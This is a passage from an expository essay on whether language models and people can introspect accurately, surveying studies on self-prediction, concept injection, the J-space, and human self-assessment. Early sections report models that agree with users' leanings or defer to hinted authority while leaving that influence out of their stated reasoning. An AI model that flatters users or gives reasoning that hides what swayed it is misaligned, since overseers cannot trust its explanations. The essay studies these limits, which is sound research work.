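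Some of these answers might have agreed with the user even without the evidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position when the evidence was absent. They also tested 11 of the models, and each identified the user's leanings from the evidence more than 80% of the time, so a failure to understand the evidence does not fully explain the omissions.

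The result matters for self-change because an agent that revises itself usually learns about its failures from logs, test results and saved notes, which also reach it through tools. Its reasoning may be least informative about how these sources influence it.

### Predicting its own answers

A model might be able to predict its own behaviour even if it cannot explain it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies without producing the replies, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour to predict the same features. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

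This is evidence of privileged access, since GPT-4o had learned from the same behaviour, but the advantage was limited to simple tasks. For some features of longer replies, the models did no better than if they had always guessed the most common outcome. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model succeeds by *self-simulation*, in which it computes the reply internally and then reports the feature. It probably could not compute a long reply this way before it starts writing.

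An agent can use self-simulation to learn what it would do, but not why. It could learn nearly all of this by answering the question and looking at the result. The training also did not clearly improve models' answers to a broader set of questions about themselves and their circumstances.

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The models were no better at this than other models predicting their behaviour. Models often leave the influence of hints out of their reasoning as well.

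### Describing tendencies learned in training

The models that Jan Betley and colleagues trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking, although their training examples contained only choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the models also had no examples of their choices in view when they answered. They therefore could not have inferred the tendency from what they had just done, which is probably how Gemini inferred its temperature setting. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that the models may have had some access to the tendency, or that the training that made them take risks may also have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking.

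*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a model can learn to describe its own trained behaviour through the simplest form of a common fine-tuning method, which adds very few adjustable weights. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations can have the same effect. If one small change can make a model both take risks and call itself a risk-taker, the model may not need to examine its behaviour to describe it. The changes are also specific to one domain, so a model that can describe one trained tendency has not necessarily gained a general ability to describe itself.

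Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report something more detailed than a broad tendency. They invented 100 characters, each of whom always faced the same type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. Each character gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher score:

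*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*

Each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, put on a common scale, and each *w* is the character's weight for that attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. They then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models were using, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

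Common sense could not help the models much in guessing the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. To confirm this, the researchers also asked the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, to report the weights. They then trained the models on correct reports for some characters and tested them on others. They also tested the models on new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights the models used.

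| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, as reported by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Imagined preferences, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Imagined preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

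A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of 0.75 means a little over half. Plunkett and colleagues note that the higher figure is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because they needed special training to reach 0.75 and were reporting how they chose on behalf of a fictional character, whereas the people described their own choices.

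The correlations for imagined preferences may have a simpler explanation. A model might choose a cereal for a new character based on what most people like, and then report the weights that most people would give. Its report would be accurate for the same reason that outsiders could explain the judgements of intelligence in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. This does not easily explain why the reports improved so much, though, since the extra training gave the models no information about the new characters. The training may have taught them to use information they had not used before, or just to use the numerical scale more consistently.

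### Facts that a model may have learned about itself

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out inference from the input, but raises a more general objection, that the reports may still come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the choice as it happens. Someone who knows they dislike coriander can say so without tasting any. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices might have disposed the models to report accurately without introspecting.

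In a follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All the models learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. The reports of two smaller models correlated negatively with the weights that guided their choices.

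Even in the largest model, accurate reports came late. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the characters' preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. This delay would be surprising if a disposition to report came automatically with every learned preference.

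Atkinson and colleagues suspect that accurate reporting depends on where in the network the preference is stored. A medium-sized model that had failed to report its preferences did markedly better when the researchers trained only its earlier layers. In models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar internal components, which suggests that the report and the choice share a cause. A shared cause would mean the reports are not accurate merely by chance, but it would not require the model to observe itself choosing.

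A stored fact about oneself is useful for planning a change if it is up to date. Before the larger Qwen3 models were trained on choices, their reports matched their behaviour moderately well, perhaps because both followed common sense. As the models learned new preferences, their reports became less accurate, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy began to recover. An agent that had just fine-tuned itself could likewise behave in a new way while its self-model still described its old behaviour.

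There is also evidence that models have no special access to their own knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with judgements of grammar. A language model that knows grammar generally assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one, so researchers can measure this knowledge without asking the model about it. They can then compare the probabilities with the model's answers when asked directly which sentence is better. If a model consulted its own knowledge when it answered, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The study found no such advantage.

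Song and colleagues' result does not contradict the results of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models specifically to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes the Song result as a failure of some smaller models, so larger ones might do better. The models could also answer questions about grammar well without introspecting, since human writing contains many opinions about grammar. A model may therefore describe its knowledge of a subject accurately without privileged access to that knowledge.

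### Errors that would mislead a diagnosis

As with Qwen3-4B's rounding rule, an inaccurate explanation does no harm if it leads to the right repair. Suppose Haiku had answered 94 instead of 95. Its schoolbook account would point to a mistake in the last column, and the fault probably would be in the path that handles last digits. If it had answered 85, the same account would suggest that it forgot to carry the 1, but the more likely fault would be a poor estimate of the total. That misdiagnosis would be harmless if the remedy were practice on more sums, because practice could improve either path. It would matter if Haiku tried to edit the part of itself that carries digits, because the trace showed no such part.

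Errors about weights can be harmless too. An agent that says it gives price a weight of 60 when the true figure is 80 still knows that price matters a lot to it. If it wanted to care less about price, it would change itself in the right direction, though perhaps it would need to do so more than once. An agent that wrongly thinks it ignores price, or that it prefers to pay more, might make the problem worse. The negative correlations in the smaller Qwen3 models are therefore more worrying than the moderate positive ones in GPT-4o.

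An omitted influence is likely to do more damage. Suppose an agent gives a wrong answer to a medical question because a professor supposedly favoured it, but its reasoning contains only medical arguments. When reviewing the mistake, the agent would probably conclude that it needs more medical knowledge, and might add medical notes to its instructions. Its deference to authority would remain and cause mistakes in law or chemistry that also looked like gaps in knowledge. If the professor had been right, there would have been no mistake to review, and the agent would have overestimated its medical ability.

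The agent could detect this kind of error by answering the question again without the professor's opinion, as the experimenters did. This takes no introspection, and another model could do it as well. But a question may contain dozens of details that could have swayed the answer, and if the agent's reasoning never mentions the professor, the agent has little reason to remove that detail first.

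## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

Language models might be able to report what they are representing as they write even if they explain their answers badly, just as people may know their present feelings better than the causes of their behaviour. Conversation alone cannot show whether models have this ability, because a genuine report and a confabulation can read the same. Researchers therefore plant a known state in a model and test whether the model reports it.

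### Planting a concept

The technique, *concept injection*, starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept in the model's activations. To obtain one, Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words left the part specific to dust. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model replied, Lindsey added the vector to its activations at that layer:

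*altered activations = normal activations + strength × concept vector*

The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not find the answer by reading it. Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report:

1. *Accuracy*: the description of the state is true.
2. *Grounding*: the description depends on the state.
3. *Internality*: that dependence does not run through the model's earlier output.
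4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The last criterion rules out success without recognition. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while making it more likely to say "love", it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love", without having recognised anything. A yes-or-no question about injected thoughts is harder to answer this way, because being more likely to say "love" does not by itself make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey treats success on such questions as indirect evidence that models meet the criterion.

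Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

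The models failed in most trials. They usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one case, when the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had shaped its answer without the model recognising it, much as "ocean-moon" led students to say "Tide". The models also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. An agent with no warning would therefore probably miss most such changes.

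Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's own reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word made sense. The result also means that interfering with a model's activations can make it claim it intended something it did not choose.

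### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of usable replies at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in the 80 trials without one.

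The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content, they should have produced more near misses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess what it is. The guess is sometimes right because the injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept anyway. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen named the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, since the models do detect something but then confabulate its content.

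Even the detection needs careful controls. At many layers, the injected models were just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one setting where this bias was low, Qwen still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald believe that some of the detection is real.

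*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a null result for the same Llama model under Lindsey's strict scoring. Its preferred explanation is that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. Lederman and Mahowald's modest success with Llama suggests that it does not lack the ability completely, though they searched many layers and strengths to find it. Training seems to matter, because Lindsey found that pretrained models not yet trained as assistants did no better than their false alarms would predict.

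### Internal changes and strange prompts

A model may detect an anomaly without identifying it as internal. Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

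Singh and colleagues think a test of introspection should meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, and some well-known experiments fail it. In these, a model is shown sentences with labels calculated from its own activations as it read them, and is asked to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numerical codes for the input words, before the model had processed them. These classifiers did as well as the models or better, so success on the task isn't good evidence that a model can read its own activations. When the researchers created labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label.

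Concept injection meets this condition because the text doesn't reveal the injection. The second condition is that the model represent its own state as a state, and accurate answers can't show that it does. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold, and it would be right every time without monitoring itself in any richer sense. The models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own replies may likewise have had privileged access without monitoring anything.

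Researchers disagree about whether this second condition is reasonable. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count anomaly detection as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report meets Lindsey's criteria. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* instead requires the model's method to be more reliable than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. For an agent choosing a self-change, this last test is the most practical of these, because the agent can consult an outsider who can learn the same thing as reliably with less computation.

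### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model that denies a change to its internal state may still have information about that change. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model whether it detected one, so it had to rely on the numbers it had stored about the earlier text. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers also calculated which answer the activations favoured at each of the 64 layers. A strong "yes" signal appeared late in the network, peaked around layer 60 and faded sharply in the last two or three layers.

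A document explaining how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. This suggests that the model had the information but did not normally use it in its answer. But it is unclear how best to elicit that information. When the researchers asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient, accuracy was highest, at 84%, after meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

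Part of the effect may also be a general loss of certainty. Injections shifted the Qwen model's answers to some unrelated questions that it tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, compared with up to 39 points for questions about injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the Qwen model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. At a late layer under the best prompt, its activations pointed to the right answer in 99.9% of cases when the concept was "programming" and 89% when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". The model therefore seems to have access to the content of at least some injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes its name more likely whether or not the model recognises anything, and that the experiment does not clearly separate this effect from recognition.

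In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no usable self-reports in eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with a combined score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In the two models where Ferrara tested probes most carefully, the probes detected the alteration from activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The information was therefore available, but ordinary training had not taught the models to report it.

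One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer about whether its computation had changed, but it tended to be less confident in that answer when the computation had changed. If one altered and one unaltered run were picked at random, the altered run would have the lower confidence about 65% of the time (a score of 0.647). An agent could not learn much from one such reading, though it might learn something by comparing many. Even then, it would learn only that something was unusual, not what had changed.

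Ferrara also cites earlier evidence that models can partly judge whether their answers are correct. This ability could help an agent decide which answers to check, but the agent would still have to work out why the wrong ones were wrong.

Zou and colleagues looked for the components that turn an internal change into a report. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model to say which. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The models also reported an injection in 11% to 37% of trials that had none. The researchers used only the concepts that the models had located best in preliminary trials. This selection may partly explain why they found an ability in small models that Ferrara did not.

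The reports depended on two small groups of *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When Zou and colleagues restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model named positions less often, even if the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have fairly specific information about a change and still answer that there was none.

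In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how demanding this kind of task is. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Before training, when the weights were random, a simple probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model had reached 89.6%.

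The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace, partly because Rubin and colleagues made it four times as large as a typical activation. A model may learn to report that trace without gaining any general ability to inspect itself. The finished model's accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers altered, and it fell to 37.7% when they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0.

### A small part of the model that it can report

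Planted concepts are unnatural, and an agent would more often need to know about the states it produces itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that Claude models are in a position to report. They measured how small changes to the activations at a given layer affect the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

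*J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in earlier activations)*

*J* is a large table of such ratios, called a Jacobian. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves what the model is generally disposed to say. The researchers could use this table to find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They call combinations of a few such patterns the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer.

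When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was prominent just before it answered "Soccer". When they swapped that pattern for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. To test whether the J-space was special, they split ordinary concept vectors into the part inside it, which held about 6% or 7% of the variation, and the part outside. They then made equal-sized swaps with each part. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

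The model also uses these patterns in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

Much of what the model does, however, bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and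 found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

These results bear on the dispute about injected thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues started Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Without an injection, Claude's most likely guess was "elephant", an arbitrary default like Qwen's "apple". When they injected a J-space pattern for a concept while Claude read the question, Claude named the concept in most trials, even though the injection stopped before the reply. Claude therefore seems able to recover the content of some earlier states. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment doesn't show that Claude would have noticed the injection. An ordinary concept vector lies mostly outside the J-space, which may be one reason Lindsey's models missed so many injections.

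The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired this work, which holds that the human brain consists largely of specialised, unconscious processes and that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They think the J-space makes information widely available within the model, as the theory requires, but they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about oneself and reason with it. They also note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

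Dehaene and Naccache point out that human introspection is also mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people invent explanations for much of the rest. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, citing the earlier Claude model that described schoolbook addition while adding in another way, but acknowledge that the evidence is still thin. The other evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's study of its own models. However, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes Neel Nanda's replication of some findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

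### From a noticed state to a diagnosis

A model may detect an injected concept because the injection makes its activations differ from what they would normally be. A fault that training has built into the weights causes no such deviation. If an agent has always deferred too much to authority, deference is part of its normal state, and a mechanism that detects anomalies would be unlikely to flag it.

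An agent that notices something odd may not be able to tell where it comes from. Singh and colleagues' models confused strange prompts with altered activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model detected injections about equally well when the prompt wrongly told it that fine-tuning had changed its weights. The right repair depends on the source. An agent should rewrite a bad instruction, start a new conversation if its activations have been disturbed, and consider retraining if the problem is in its weights.

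The J-space could help a model diagnose some of its errors. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. If it had reached the wrong total and could report these intermediate results, it could find the step that went wrong. That might be enough to choose a remedy, such as practice in addition, but it would not show which attention heads or weights caused the error.

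For more automatic skills, a model's report could describe the wrong thing altogether. Claude tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break lines in the right place, but this count normally stays out of the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the count, it appeared there, and Claude answered 46. Shifting the J-space numbers from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke its lines. An agent that tried to repair its line breaks by correcting the number it reports would be changing something that does not affect them.

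## Predicting and judging the effects of a change to oneself

An agent that has worked out what to change about itself still has to predict what the change will do and later judge whether it helped. To judge this, the agent has to compare its present self with an earlier one, which a person can only remember. People and language models make mistakes at both stages, and thinking harder often doesn't correct them.

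### How people expect to feel

People often change something about themselves because they expect to feel better afterwards. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have argued that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings, an error known as the *impact bias*. According to *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people are often right about whether they will feel good or bad and which emotion they will feel, but they are worse at predicting how strong it will be at first and how long it will last.

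*Time heals all wounds?* cites a study by Barbara Mellers and Peter McGraw that included dieters, who predicted how they would feel when they learned whether they had lost weight. They predicted stronger feelings than they later reported. People keep making such errors even after similar experiences have turned out less extreme than they expected. One explanation is that extreme cases are easier to remember, so a dieter may picture the most dramatic weight loss they have heard of instead of a typical one.

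In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. As *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* summarises the argument, people can accurately predict how they will feel about an event, but most questionnaires make them seem to overestimate how strongly they will feel in general. Suppose researchers ask a voter how unhappy she will be if her candidate loses, and she answers with the loss in mind. After the election they ask how happy she is in general, so she considers her whole life. The two answers will differ even if she predicted her reaction to the loss perfectly. Wilson and Gilbert defended the impact bias in a reply, Levine and colleagues answered them, and the dispute continues.

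The same confusion could mislead someone planning a change even if Levine and colleagues are right. A man may correctly expect to be delighted about having lost weight, but he will spend most of the day thinking about other things. If he wanted to be happier in general, he could not decide whether the diet was worth the effort just by accurately predicting how he would feel about his weight.

More recent research is mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the claim that people generally overestimate their future feelings too simple, because some studies have found accurate forecasts and others have found underestimates. *Using emotion to guide decisions* examined real decisions, including medical students' rankings of hospital training programmes, and found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than their frequency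 or duration. Students who predicted intensity more accurately were also more satisfied with their programmes several months later. Good forecasts may have helped them choose well, but a programme that turned out as promised could also have made a student both accurate and satisfied.

### When analysing reasons makes a choice worse

Thinking more carefully may not improve a poor forecast. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed why they liked or disliked various strawberry jams agreed less with experts than students who did not. But disagreeing with experts about jam is not necessarily a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, judged people's choices by how satisfied they were later.

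Forty-three women at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then offered each woman a poster to take home and left the room while she chose. Of the women who had written about their studies and career plans, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had written about the posters.

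About 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would accept for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied overall on these measures. Yet just before choosing, they had liked their posters at least as much as the other women had liked theirs, so they had no sign that they were making a worse choice.

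Wilson and colleagues think the women could easily say what was good about a cat photograph but not what they liked about a Monet. On average, they gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it. Their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. Like confabulated reasons, these were probably poor explanations of what the women had liked at first, but they still influenced the choice. Once the posters were on the wall, the reasons would have faded and the women's usual tastes would have returned.

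This explanation implies that the women whose reasons led them to choose a humorous poster should have been the least satisfied. They were, but the experimenters reached only six of them, and the women were grouped by their own choice of poster, not at random. The effect on satisfaction also appeared mainly among women with little education in art. Wilson and colleagues do not recommend avoiding introspection altogether. They cite evidence that people can focus on a feeling without distorting it if they do not try to explain it, and they expect analysing reasons to do little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as with a can opener. Repeating the exercise does not seem to help, since in another of their studies people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

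Someone planning a change may give too much weight to the benefits that are easiest to describe. A woman deciding whether to give up painting for a more useful hobby could list the advantages of learning accounting and still miss painting a month later.

### Judging a change after making it

Someone who has made a change can compare how they feel now with how they felt before, but their expectations may affect the comparison. *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues, 2021) studied people who regularly took very small doses of psychedelic drugs such as LSD. Many users say this *microdosing* improves their well-being and creativity. The researchers recruited people who already planned to microdose and taught them to hide from themselves whether they were taking the drug.

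Participants put their microdoses into opaque capsules and prepared identical empty ones as placebos. They sorted the capsules into weekly envelopes, added codes they could not read, shuffled the envelopes and drew four. Scanning the codes let the researchers, but not the participants, see what each person had taken. The draw gave each person microdoses for four weeks, for two weeks or not at all. Of the 240 people who started, 191 finished.

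The group that microdosed for four weeks reported greater well-being, mindfulness and life satisfaction, and less paranoia. Any of them could reasonably have concluded that the drug was working. But the placebo group also reported more mindfulness and less paranoia. Its gains in well-being and life satisfaction were not statistically significant, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The trial does not rule out a real benefit. The estimated advantage of microdosing for well-being was 2.5 points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 8), compared with a total improvement of 4.2 points in the microdosing group.

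People's beliefs about what their capsules contained predicted how they felt better than the actual contents did. Among people who took the same kind of capsule, those who guessed it was a microdose gave significantly better ratings in 21 of 22 comparisons. Participants recorded their guesses after the ratings, so some may have guessed "microdose" because they felt well. However, 86% later said they had been wondering about the capsule before anyone asked. One participant reported unusual focus and more vivid colours, then learned that every capsule had been empty.

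Such people may have been right that they felt better, but they were mistaken about the cause, and that mistake would matter when they decided whether to keep taking the drug.

A feeling can also be a poor guide when expectation has little influence on it. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed for 14 nights. Their attention and memory kept getting worse, but their feelings of sleepiness increased only slightly after the first few days. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes a similar pattern in several experiments, in which felt sleepiness rose clearly after the first short night and modestly afterwards. The impairment from repeated short nights can eventually match that from several days without sleep, according to *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*.

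Two later experiments show how far feelings of sleepiness and performance can diverge. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 4.7 on a nine-point scale after four short nights and was still 4.7 after seven. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people who spent five hours a night in bed had more and more lapses of attention, with the number rising more than twice as fast in the second week as in the first. These experiments involved different people, but Van Dongen and colleagues measured both sleepiness and performance in the same people.

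Someone who cuts down on sleep to get more work done might feel terrible for a few days and then believe they have adapted. They may be right about how sleepy they feel and wrong only in treating that as a measure of how well they can think. A reaction-time test would reveal the decline in their performance, which they would not find by examining the feeling more closely.

People can misjudge changes to their working habits too. In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but timing showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts who were not taking part had also predicted a large saving, so the error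 was not limited to people judging themselves.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the trial tested only tools from early 2025. METR (2025) treats people's inability to estimate the effect as a more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the real savings were larger, because many people refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. People who are convinced that a change has helped may be unwilling to undo it for long enough to test whether it did.

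Knowing about past errors may make people more cautious. In a survey of AI users published in May (METR, 2026), respondents said that AI had made them faster by a median factor of three and raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, which METR thinks may be because they had the earlier findings in mind. Their caution may be sensible, but it does not establish how much AI actually raised the value of their work.

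### Evidence from outside

In these cases, more reflection would mostly have given people more of the evidence that misled them. A participant could have studied their mood closely without learning what was in the capsule. The placebo helped by separating the drug's effect from the effect of believing one had taken it. The reaction-time tests and task timings did not rely on how people felt. METR also assigned tasks at random, which made it unlikely that people had used AI mainly on the easier ones.

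These methods have limits. Participants in the microdosing trial correctly guessed what they had taken 72% of the time, compared with about 62% expected by chance. *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* reports that in fields such as pain and psychiatry, only 2% to 7% of trials say whether blinding worked, and that it failed in about half of those. Blinding is impossible for some changes, such as a change of career. Researchers also measure only the outcomes they choose. A programmer who finds work more pleasant with AI might reasonably prefer to use it even if the work takes longer.

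Friends and relatives can also provide outside evidence. The psychologist Simine Vazire has compared people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by people who know them. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, she and Mehl tested both kinds of rating against what people did each day. From this and related work, she concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

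Vazire (2010) argues in *Who Knows What About a Person?* that people are the better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as a tendency to worry, while others are better judges of traits that people care about being seen to have, such as intelligence. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. Some people rated themselves too highly and others too low, so someone cannot correct their self-image just by assuming that it is too favourable. Close friends and relatives often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, but they rated the more intelligent and attractive people higher.

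This research concerns fairly stable traits, but it suggests whom to consult about a change. A man trying to worry less can probably judge his own progress, but one trying to become wittier should ask the people he talks to. Preferably, they should not know that he is trying, because friends who do may share his expectations.

### Models' forecasts of their own training

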